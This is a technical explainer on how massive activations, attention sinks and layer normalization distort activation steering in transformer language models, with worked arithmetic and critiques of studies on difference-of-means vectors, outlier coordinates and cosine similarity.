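# Attention sinks, massive activations and layer normalization as pitfalls for activation steering

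## What are steering, massive activations, attention sinks and layer normalization?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the internal values it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. Partway through the computation, the experimenter adds a vector to the activations or removes a component from them, and the model continues from the altered values. A suitable vector makes a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, more or less likely. Researchers can also use steering to test whether a direction has a causal role in a behaviour. It has some causal role if adding it brings the behaviour about and removing it suppresses the behaviour.

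In transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, a few coordinates of the internal state hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and a few tokens receive most of the attention. The model also rescales its internal state before every processing step, so the step does not depend on the state's length. The simplest picture of steering omits these features and treats internal states as points in a space where all coordinates matter about equally and a step of a given length has the same effect everywhere. In practice, these features can contaminate a steering vector, change the meaning of its strength, distort comparisons between vectors and keep the removal of a direction from working as intended.

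### One layer of a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. Many tokenizers put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA2-13B, whose weights Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers and a d of 5,120.

Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call a "feed-forward block". Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector at each token position, so this vector accumulates the outputs of all blocks up to that point. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state, h, and the length of h is its norm, ‖h‖ = √(Σᵢ hᵢ²).

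In the pre-norm design, which Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, describe as the choice in most large language models, a block reads a normalized copy of the hidden state and adds its output to the original:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

A hidden state therefore exists in two versions, raw and normalized. Steering usually edits the raw version in the residual stream, while the blocks take the normalized version as input. Much of what goes wrong in steering comes from the difference between the two.

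The attention block is the only place where information moves from one token to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every token. To update token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of every token j up to and including i:

scoreᵢⱼ = (queryᵢ · keyⱼ) / √(head dimension)

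The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights, pᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreᵢₖ), which add up to one for each token i. The head's output at token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · valueⱼ. The MLP block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

### RMSNorm and the loss of length

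The common form of normalization in current models is RMSNorm. It first computes the root mean square of the entries of a hidden state and then divides every entry by it:

rms(h) = √(Σᵢ hᵢ² / d) = ‖h‖ / √d

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / rms(h) = gᵢ · √d · hᵢ / ‖h‖

The gᵢ are the gains, one learned multiplier per coordinate. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) omits them from the formula because the linear map after every RMSNorm can absorb them. Without the gains, the output has norm √d, about 71.6 in LLaMA2-13B, whatever the norm of the input.

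RMSNorm discards the length of h. Multiplying h by any positive number c multiplies every entry and the root mean square by c. The two factors cancel, so RMSNorm(c·h) = RMSNorm(h). For example, (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.85, 1.13). Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, but this makes no practical difference at these sizes.

The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a gain and adds a learned bias. The standard deviation also scales with the input, so the input's length cancels here too. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) conclude in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that in pre-norm models with either kind of normalization, the next block depends far more on the direction of a hidden state than on its scale.

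The norm of a hidden state still matters inside the residual stream, because it determines how far adding a vector of fixed size can turn the hidden state. Adding a vector of norm 10 at a right angle turns a hidden state of norm 10 by 45 degrees and a hidden state of norm 1,000 by about half a degree.

### Adding, averaging, ablating and comparing directions

The basic steering operation adds a vector v to the hidden state:

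h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α is the steering strength. Because the norms of hidden states vary between models, layers and tokens, α is less informative than the relative strength, α‖v‖ / ‖h‖, which is the norm of the added vector divided by the norm of the hidden state. The experimenter must also choose a layer and whether to add the vector at every token or only at some, such as those the model generates.

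The usual source of v is a difference of means. The experimenter collects m prompts a₁, a₂ and so on that show a behaviour and n prompts b₁, b₂ and so on that do not, records the hidden state at a fixed layer and token position for each, and subtracts the averages:

v = (1/m) Σᵢ h(aᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ h(bᵢ)

Hidden states at a given layer tend to share a large component called the common mode, which is roughly their overall mean. Subtracting one group from the other cancels this component to the extent that it is equal in both. The result reflects the behaviour of interest and anything else that differs between the prompts, such as topic, length or punctuation.

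Direction ablation removes something instead. Let u be a direction of length one, often v / ‖v‖. The component of h along u is the number h·u, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

After the edit, h′·u is zero. Hidden states with a larger component along u change more, and those whose component is zero don't change. Plain addition, by contrast, moves every hidden state by the same vector.

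To judge whether two directions are alike, researchers compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A common way to check whether an edit has damaged the model is to measure perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of a text. A model that predicts well has low perplexity, and a sharp rise after steering signals damage.

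### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that is unusually large or variable at many tokens. A massive activation is a very large value of one residual stream coordinate at one token, and such values occur at very few tokens. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention weight regardless of its content.

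Most later work uses the definition of massive activations from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). An entry in a hidden state is a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across the layer's hidden states. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short text, a layer's hidden states contain about 40,000 entries, and at most four of them meet this definition.

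Sun, Chen and colleagues also checked whether massive activations were the same thing as outlier dimensions. Under a criterion that Dettmers and colleagues proposed in 2022, a coordinate is an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeds 6 at more than 25 percent of layers and 6 percent of tokens. Over 100 text sequences, LLaMA2-7B has 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them is a coordinate that holds massive activations. An experimenter who leaves the first token out of an average therefore avoids the massive activations at that token but keeps every outlier dimension.

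Gu and colleagues introduced the sink rate, the share of heads in the whole model that have an attention sink. A head has a sink if the weight it gives to the first token, averaged over the tokens of a text, exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.3. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to Meta's Llama 3.1 family with a much stricter threshold of 0.8 and still found sinks in 46 percent of heads in the 8B model, 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. Their introduction describes the last figure as the share of all attention that goes to the BOS token, but it is the share of heads that have a sink.

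### How large massive activations are, and where they sit

The sizes that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured remain the standard illustration, although the models date from 2023.

| Model | Two largest entries | Median entry | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | starting token; first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | starting token only |
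| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | starting token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the two entries in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of 14.6 and 8.0, about one percent of the mean. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that they act as fixed biases that the model generates internally. Setting them to zero ruins the performance of some models but barely affects others.

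Massive activations occupy the middle layers of the network. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B they appear at layer 4, and *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) independently traced a burst of large norm on the BOS token to the MLP block of that layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models of the Llama and Qwen families and named it "rise-plateau-fall". One or two early blocks write the extreme values. These values persist because later blocks only add to the residual stream, and what they add at the same coordinates is typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the extreme values by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. Experimenters commonly steer in the middle layers, which lie on the plateau.

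Why these tokens and no others? In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that the MLP block responsible behaves like an amplifier tuned to one direction. Write x for the normalized hidden state and s for a particular trigger direction. The block's output at an affected coordinate k is then approximately

λₖ (s · x)²

with a very large constant λₖ. For most tokens the product s·x is close to zero and nothing happens. For a token that lies along s the output explodes, and because the affected coordinates share almost the same trigger direction, they rise together and in fixed proportions.

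The first token reaches the trigger direction because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. All its attention goes to itself, so the attention block reduces to one fixed linear map that pushes nearly any token in that direction. In the seven models, more than 98 percent of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so at later positions. Periods and newlines reach the trigger direction in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in early heads.

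*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge in a single layer, after which their direction stays stable. But in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found exceptions among the eighteen models they examined. The values climb in several steps in Falcon-2-11B and keep growing with depth in some models from Gemma, Google's open-weight family. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, these activations also appeared on content words such as "polished" and "cold". In all eighteen models, massive activations were still few in number and confined to a few fixed coordinates.

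Owen and colleagues compared runs with and without the BOS token. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models showed clear massive activations with the token and none without it. This matters for steering experiments because a detail of prompt formatting can determine whether massive activations occur in the data.

A list of affected coordinates also does not carry over from one model to another. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m, a small research model, trained with different random seeds. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. Within a training run, the largest coordinates settle early and do not vary with the input text. McClendon and colleagues also warn that the absolute threshold of 100 misses small models, which show the same pattern at lower values, and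 that the ratio to the median can rise during training while the largest entry shrinks, because the median shrinks faster.

### What normalization does to a massive activation

LLaMA2-13B makes the arithmetic easy, because only two entries matter. At the starting token,

‖h‖ ≈ √(1,264² + 781²) ≈ 1,486

rms(h) ≈ 1,486 / √5,120 ≈ 21

If each of the other 5,118 entries had a magnitude of 0.4, together they would add only about 819 to a sum of squares of 2.2 million. RMSNorm therefore divides every entry by about 21. Before it applies the gains, the two large entries become about 61 and 38, and an ordinary entry of 0.4 becomes 0.02. At a token where all entries have magnitude 0.4, the root mean square is 0.4 and the same entry becomes 1. The next block thus receives the ordinary content of the starting token about fifty times weaker than that of other tokens. The gains change these figures by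 a different factor in each coordinate, sometimes a large one. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that coordinate 2100 also has an outlying normalization weight, which Zhao and colleagues had found in 2023.

Because only direction matters, doubling both large entries in this example would leave the normalized vector almost unchanged. Doubling only the larger one would turn the vector by roughly 15 degrees, a real but modest change for an intervention of size 1,264.

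After normalization, a token with massive activations is close to a vector with only two non-zero entries. The ratio between those entries is nearly fixed, so the next block receives almost the same input for all such tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between these tokens in LLaMA2-7B varied before the block that writes the extreme values and was close to 1 after it.

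This can explain the attention sink. A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized hidden state by a matrix. If only two entries of that state are non-zero, the key is a combination of two rows of the matrix and is practically the same for every text. In heads that show sinks, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the sink token reliably gets the highest score. Measurements by Gu and colleagues in LLaMA3-8B agree with this account. The first token's hidden state is far longer than average, but its key is shorter than average, and the high attention scores come from the small angle between the key and the queries.

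The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear is also consistent with massive activations producing sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layer where massive activations jump with the layer where attention to the BOS token jumps. The massive activations come two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. This order doesn't show that massive activations are necessary for sinks, however. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with other forms of normalization, sinks formed even where the extreme values had mostly vanished. Massive activations are therefore the usual way sinks form in pre-norm models, but not the only possible way.

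### Why models form sinks

The most widely accepted explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes a token's attention weights add up to one, even in a head whose function is irrelevant to the current text. Cancedda argues that the surplus attention has to go somewhere, and that training favours a place where it interferes least with predicting the next word. Barbero and colleagues give an example from Gemma 7B, where one head in the first layer responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In their example, the apostrophe's value vector has the largest norm of all the tokens and the BOS token's has the smallest. Attending to the BOS token therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the head is in effect switched off.

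If softmax is responsible for sinks, removing it should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately and does not force the weights to add up to one. Models of up to one billion parameters trained this way developed no sinks. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation because the experiment changes the supposed cause and leaves the rest of the design in place, though it does not reach the scale of current models.

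Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a sink contributes anything the model uses. Gu and colleagues describe it as a store for extra attention that contributes nothing to the output. Sun, Chen and colleagues decomposed the output of the attention blocks in LLaMA2-7B and found that the sink tokens contribute an almost identical vector at every position, which amounts to a constant bias. Under both descriptions, the contribution carries no information about the text.

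Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also slow down mixing. Each attention block blends information across tokens, and over many layers and long texts this makes the tokens' hidden states more alike, until the model can no longer tell them apart. Attention to a nearly empty token avoids this blending. To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token. This test is weaker than it looks, because Owen and colleagues found that Gemma models also predict text worse without that token, and a disturbed model may spread changes further for other reasons.

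Their training runs are more persuasive. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at a context of 128 tokens and became more common as the context grew, while the models reached similar losses. The rise in the sink rate from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B supports the same conclusion, but those models differ in depth, width and number of heads at once.

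In a further experiment by Barbero and colleagues, a model that always saw the BOS token in first position during training had a sink rate of 91 percent. When the token was removed at test time, the rate fell to 0.05 percent and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A model trained without the BOS token formed a sink on whatever token came first, at a rate of 65 percent, and reached nearly the same loss as the first model had with the token. So the sink forms at the first position, but a model can come to depend on a particular token being there.

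McClendon and colleagues build on a proposal by Chen and colleagues that training explains why the activations behind a sink grow so large. During training, a token that many later tokens attend to collects error signals, or gradients, from all of them. Normalization divides a gradient by the root mean square of the hidden state, so a large hidden state limits the gradient that reaches the sink token. When McClendon and colleagues zeroed the large entries of a sink token one at a time, the gradient changed as this predicts, with its size times the root mean square staying roughly constant. But removing the largest entry lowered the root mean square by only about 5 percent in their test. In LLaMA2-13B, on the figures above, the same removal would nearly halve it, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to models where one or two entries dominate.

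## How do outlier dimensions get into a steering vector, and should they be removed?

A difference of means subtracts one average from the other in each coordinate, so any amount they share cancels, however large. An extreme value therefore affects the steering vector only if it adds more to one average than to the other.

### When extreme values cancel and when they leak

The BOS token comes first and can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at a given layer is the same in every prompt. If all prompts have the same length and the experimenter averages over all their tokens, the BOS token contributes equally to both averages and cancels when they are subtracted. Without a BOS token, the first token is an ordinary word and the cancellation is slightly imperfect. In LLaMA2-13B, for example, the largest entry in the first token's hidden state averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation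 of 14.6. With 100 prompts in each set, the two averages at that token would typically differ by 14.6 × √(2/100) ≈ 2.1. Averaging over 20 tokens reduces this to about 0.1.

Outlier activations do not fully cancel when the positive and negative prompts differ in length. An entry of −1,277.5 at the first token contributes −63.9 to the average over a 20-token prompt and −51.1 to the average over a 25-token prompt. If the positive prompts have 25 tokens and the negative ones 20, the difference in length alone adds 12.8 to that coordinate of the vector, whatever the behaviour.

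Delimiters can leak even when the lengths match. In LLaMA2-7B the first period or newline also carries massive activations, and one set of prompts may well contain more punctuation than the other. Suppose every prompt has 20 tokens and the first full stop has an entry of 800 in a coordinate that is near zero everywhere else. All positive prompts contain a full stop, but only half of the negative ones do. Then:

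- the average over a prompt with a full stop is 800 / 20 = 40 in that coordinate
- the mean over the positive prompts is 40
- the mean over the negative prompts is (40 + 0) / 2 = 20
- the difference is 20

If the real concept difference has length 5 and lies in other coordinates, the steering vector has length √(20² + 5²) ≈ 20.6. Its cosine similarity is 20 / 20.6 ≈ 0.97 with the axis of the punctuation coordinate and 5 / 20.6 ≈ 0.24 with the concept. Rescaling this vector to length 10 and adding it moves the hidden state by 9.7 along the punctuation coordinate and by 2.4 along the concept.

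Outlier dimensions can enter a steering vector even when the experimenter reads a single token that has no massive activations. If a coordinate has standard deviation σ across prompts and each set has n prompts, chance alone produces a difference of about σ√(2/n) between the two sets' means. With 250 prompts in each set, this is about 0.04 for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.9 for one with a standard deviation of 10, so the second coordinate adds about twenty times as much noise to the vector.

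### Ways to keep extreme values out

The table shows six procedures applied to the full-stop example. The standardizing row assumes that the coordinates holding the concept have a standard deviation of 1.

| Procedure | Difference in the affected coordinate | Cosine with that coordinate's axis |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 20 | 0.97 |
| Read the last token only | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out sink tokens | 0 | 0 |
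| Centre on the overall mean | 20 | 0.97 |
| Clip all entries at 20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Standardize each coordinate | 1.15 | 0.23 |

Reading only the last token works if that token is not a sink. When a one-sentence prompt to LLaMA2-7B ends in its only full stop, the massive activation is at that full stop, and the difference in the example would be 400 instead of 20. Chat prompts usually end in control tokens that mark the start of the model's answer, and these appear to be safer. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a single coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B accounted for 32 percent of the variance at tokens in the request. At the last control token, that coordinate did not distort the measurements, and standardizing hardly changed them.

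Leaving out sink tokens also removes the leak, if the experimenter can find them. In some models, massive activations can occur on content words, so a list of delimiters may not be enough. A safer filter drops every token whose norm is many times the median norm at that layer, though this has no effect on outlier dimensions.

Centring subtracts the overall mean m from every hidden state. In a difference of two means it has no effect at all:

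(μ₊ − m) − (μ₋ − m) = μ₊ − μ₋

Centring helps when there is no negative set and the steering vector is the mean of the positive prompts, because that mean contains the whole common mode. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that averages over all prompt tokens and centres on the mean of the class means. These two steps alone would leave the full-stop leak in place. The method then projects the difference onto a small set of directions derived from the contrast between the classes. To test for leakage, the experimenters planted an irrelevant topic in the data and measured the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic's direction. The same check is easier for an outlier dimension, because its direction is a coordinate axis and the cosine is the size of that entry divided by the norm of the vector.

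Clipping caps every entry at a chosen limit. In the example, it shrinks the leak to a tenth of the concept difference, but the limit is arbitrary, and a low one also clips outlier dimensions that carry content. *Steering Awareness* (2025) includes another robust option, the geometric median, among its methods for building steering vectors. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all data points, and a distant point has no more influence on it than a near one. Whether it helps depends on what the data points are. If they are individual tokens, the full stop is one point in twenty, and its value of 800 gives it no extra influence. If they are prompt averages, every positive prompt has the value 40 in the affected coordinate, so the median there is also 40 and the leak can remain.

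Standardizing divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Reblitz-Richardson recommends it as the main repair, with standard deviations computed from tokens of the same kind and format, excluding sink tokens. The experimenter must also exclude sink tokens from the means, because otherwise a leaked difference of 20 is divided by the small standard deviation of ordinary tokens and stays large. Standardizing is mainly a repair for measurements. Multiplying the standardized vector by the standard deviations, to return it to the units of the residual stream, restores the original vector, including the leak.

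### Outlier coordinates in real models and real directions

How serious the problem is depends on the model. At tokens of the request, Reblitz-Richardson found that one coordinate held 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, against 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4 percent for the top coordinate of OLMo-3-7B. A related measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions share the variance. With λᵢ as the variance along the i-th principal direction, it is

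(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The effective dimensionality was 1.0 in Qwen, 1.5 in Llama and 43 in OLMo. Standardizing raised it to 39, 89 and 94, respectively. One direction can hold nearly all the variance in Qwen, even though the coordinate with the largest variance holds only 59 percent, because coordinates with massive activations rise together in fixed proportions. The steering vectors were also affected. In Qwen, the difference-of-means vectors from two distinct moral datasets had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the shared outlier.

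*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a similar contrast. The largest activations were around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while the other models needed hundreds. The low figure for Llama-3-8B is surprising because Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state in the same model had a very large norm. The most likely explanation is that the two studies sampled different tokens. If so, whether a model appears to have massive activations can depend on the dataset.

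*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, by Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), provides the most detailed evidence about the coordinates of a steering vector itself. They examined the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-Mini and Mistral-Small-3.2. They read the hidden states at the last token before the answer, so their vectors avoid the leak from averaging over tokens.

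In all four models, the vector's coordinates were distributed roughly as a Gaussian around zero, with heavy tails. Siu and colleagues counted outliers using a threshold of 2.5 times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. Phi-4-Mini had one outlier coordinate and Qwen3-4B had eight, out of thousands. Some outliers were positive and others negative, with no pattern across models.

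Siu and colleagues then kept only the largest coordinates and measured how much of the vector's effect on behaviour remained. Keeping the 51 to 54 percent of coordinates that held 95 percent of the squared length preserved 97 to 102 percent of the effect. Keeping about 10 percent of the coordinates preserved up to half of it. Siu and colleagues call this sparsity and conclude that the models encode refusal partly along particular coordinate axes.

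The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because the measured vectors are hardly more concentrated than chance would make them. A vector of random Gaussian coordinates needs about 55 percent of them to reach 95 percent of its squared length. Siu and colleagues tried to rule out chance by rotating the vector at random and keeping the same number of its largest coordinates. The effect fell to between 1 and 11 percent. But they did not rotate the model's activations along with the vector, so the rotated vector pointed in an unrelated direction and would probably have had little effect even with all its coordinates. A second test used only the small coordinates and preserved at most 15 percent of the effect, which is also unsurprising because those coordinates hold very little of the vector's squared length.

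The study shows that outliers need not dominate an ordinary difference of means taken at a suitable token. None of these tests removes only the one to eight outlier coordinates, so they don't measure how much those coordinates contribute. Individual attention and MLP blocks did not concentrate their largest outputs in the coordinates where the vector was largest, so Siu and colleagues infer that the pattern arises from the sum of many blocks.

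Steering also damaged text prediction in Phi-4-Mini, where applying the full vector at every earlier block raised perplexity from 9.64 to 12.23. A version restricted to fewer coordinates and fewer blocks raised it by only 0.11. In the other three models, neither version raised it by more than 0.27. The improvement in Phi-4-Mini may have little to do with the choice of coordinates, because the restricted version also used fewer blocks.

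### Why a longer vector is not a stronger one

It is tempting to read the length of a difference of means as a sign of how strongly the model represents a behaviour. But the length also depends on how well the individual examples agree. Suppose each pair of prompts gives a difference of length L, and two such differences have an average cosine similarity of c. For a large number of pairs, the length of their mean is approximately

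‖v‖ ≈ L√c

Two differences of length 10 that point in opposite directions average to zero, although each is as long as before.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured this cancellation for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 500 pairs for each. On average, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. By the formula above, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.25 and less than about 0.06. The lengths of the individual differences varied by a similar relative amount in all datasets, so Braun attributes unreliable steering mainly to disagreement in direction.

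In Braun's data, a vector could be a warning sign if it is short relative to the differences it was computed from. Length alone can mislead, because a leak can also lengthen a vector. In the earlier example, the full stops lengthened it from 5 to 20.6 without increasing the part that represents the concept.

Small samples have a similar effect, because random differences between prompts do not average out. If the true mean difference is μ and the variances of all coordinates add up to S, the expected squared length of an average over n pairs is

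‖μ‖² + S/n

If individual differences have a root-mean-square length of 10 and their true mean has a length of 2.5, then S = 100 − 6.25 = 93.75. A vector from 5 pairs has a length of about 5 and a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the true direction. With 250 pairs, the length falls by about half, to about 2.6, and the cosine similarity rises to 0.97.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw this pattern when they varied the amount of data. The raw difference shrank as they added examples, yet steering improved and the model benefited from higher steering strengths. They also tested whether separation between positive and negative examples predicts success. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including punctuation habits, personality traits and impressions of public figures, the correlation between separation and the average trait score of the steered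 text was −0.045 (p = 0.756).

This null result is ambiguous because Bas and Novak define separation in two ways. They first describe it as a difference between activations, but when explaining their statistics they describe it as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. If they used the scores, the result has no direct bearing on vector length.

Braun did find a geometric measure that predicted success. It divides the distance between the two groups along the steering direction by their spread:

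d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋) / 2)

Across the 36 behaviours, those with a higher d′ tended to have larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. Dividing by the spread matters most for outliers. In the full-stop example, the affected coordinate has a difference of 20 but a d′ of only 1.4, because the negative prompts are split between 0 and 40. A concept difference of 5 with a standard deviation of 1 has a d′ of 5. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Braun measured success by the model's preference between two fixed answers, while Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 grade free text.

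### Are extreme dimensions artifacts or meaningful features?

The repairs described so far treat extreme values as contamination. Reblitz-Richardson's results support this for measurements of geometry. Standardizing turned a nearly one-dimensional space into one with dozens of usable directions, and it did not change the conclusions about OLMo, which was already well-behaved. However, the evidence comes from one research programme, which showed each failure in only one or two models.

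The repairs can also lead to opposite conclusions. One test in Qwen measured how much of the refusal direction lay within a set of moral directions. After standardizing, the overlap was 0.20, above the 0.10 for control directions. After projecting out the dominant dimensions instead, it was 0.21, well below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. The two methods disagreed in the same way in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson advises changing the prompt format or the token position in such cases, because adjusting the numbers can't recover information missing from the measurement.

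Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, argue that extreme dimensions are meaningful and that steering works better when it uses only them. Their method, Critical Dimension Steering, scores each coordinate j by its typical size on prompts from a subject area. Over L layers, N prompts and T tokens per prompt, the score is

sⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ (1/N) Σₙ |(1/T) Σₜ hⱼ|

where hⱼ is the value of coordinate j at one layer, prompt and token. The method keeps the k coordinates with the highest scores and sets the others to zero in the steering vector:

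h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v)

Here m is one at each selected coordinate and zero elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The selection depends on where the hidden states are large, whereas Siu and colleagues kept the coordinates where the difference between the two sets was large.

Roh and colleagues set single coordinates to zero in every layer and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Removing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 73.3 to 22.0 percent and that of Gemma-2-2B from 56.5 to 42.0 percent. Removing the coordinate ranked 100th lowered accuracy by only one or two points. When Roh and colleagues selected 100 coordinates by size alone, those included 89 percent of the ten most damaging ones.

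They also looked at which tokens activate these coordinates in Gemma-2-2B. Coordinate 2106 was largest on words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and coordinate 1046 responded to numbers and mathematical symbols. Coordinate 334, which ranked first in both biology and mathematics, responded to words that name or belong to the current topic.

Critical Dimension Steering, which steers through only the selected coordinates, raised Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy on MMLU by 3.09 points, while steering through the whole vector raised it by 1.51. Each subject had its own vector, built from questions the model had answered correctly and incorrectly. Critical Dimension Steering did better than the whole vector in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18. In formal logic, the whole vector lowered accuracy by 8 points, while Critical Dimension Steering left it unchanged.

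These gains are small for the size of the test. Each subject had 50 evaluation questions, so one answer changes the score by two points, and the average advantage is less than one question per subject. Roh and colleagues report each method's best result over all settings. Critical Dimension Steering has one extra setting, the number of coordinates, so its search covers more combinations and is more likely to find a good score by luck.

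In a second experiment, on refusals, Roh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate text quality from 1 to 5. Quality fell with steering strength under every method. At similar quality, the restricted vector had a stronger effect than the whole vector, although it changed only 13 percent of the coordinates. Even so, the text it produced at its strongest effect scored only a little above 2. Random sets with the same number of coordinates had weaker effects and also damaged the text. A random set probably retains less of the vector's length, which would make comparisons at equal steering strength unfair, but even at higher strengths the random sets did not match the restricted vector's effect.

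A collapse in accuracy after masking is not enough to show that a coordinate stores knowledge of biology or algebra. Roh and colleagues zeroed each coordinate at all tokens, including the BOS token, where coordinate 334 has an average value of 2,048 across layers, compared with around 130 to 150 on content words. Zeroing such a coordinate can remove a massive activation that the attention sinks depend on, which Sun, Chen and colleagues had already shown ruins some models.

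The BOS token can also affect which coordinates are selected and the values in the steering vector. In a 100-token prompt, it adds about 20 to the average of coordinate 334, whatever the subject. If correctly answered questions average 100 tokens and the others average 120, this difference in length adds about 3.4 to coordinate 334 of the steering vector. Critical Dimension Steering keeps that contribution because it selects the coordinates with the largest averages.

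The activations on content words are harder to dismiss. Coordinate 2106 stays near 40 on biological terms, far from the extreme values at the BOS token, and deleting every unusually large dimension would remove it. Both sides may be right about different values, sometimes within the same coordinate. In coordinate 334, the value of 2,048 at the BOS token carries no information about the text, but the smaller values on later words appear to track its topic. This is a reason to leave sink tokens out of the averages and keep the outlier dimensions unless a test shows that they add only noise. To test Roh and colleagues' claim directly, an experimenter could leave sink tokens out of both the scores and the steering vector, then check whether the selected coordinates still outperform the whole vector.

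## When does cosine similarity between directions mislead?

The coordinates that contaminate a steering vector can also make two unrelated directions look alike, or hide a real resemblance between them. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ cᵢ, where cᵢ = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each term in a dot product multiplies one entry from each vector, so a coordinate that is ten times larger than another in both vectors contributes a hundred times as much to the cosine. Suppose two vectors both have the value 30 in one coordinate, and the rest of each vector has length 10 and is orthogonal to the rest of the other. Each vector has a squared length of 900 + 100 = 1,000 and their dot product is 900, so their cosine is 0.9. Without the shared coordinate, it would be 0. If the remaining parts have a cosine of c instead, the full vectors have a cosine of 0.9 + 0.1c, which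 is between 0.8 and 1 for any c.

| Values in the large coordinate | Remainders | Cosine | Cosine without that coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | orthogonal | 0.9 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 | opposite | 0.8 | −1 |
| 30 and −30 | identical | −0.8 | 1 |
| 30 and 0 | identical | 0.32 | 1 |

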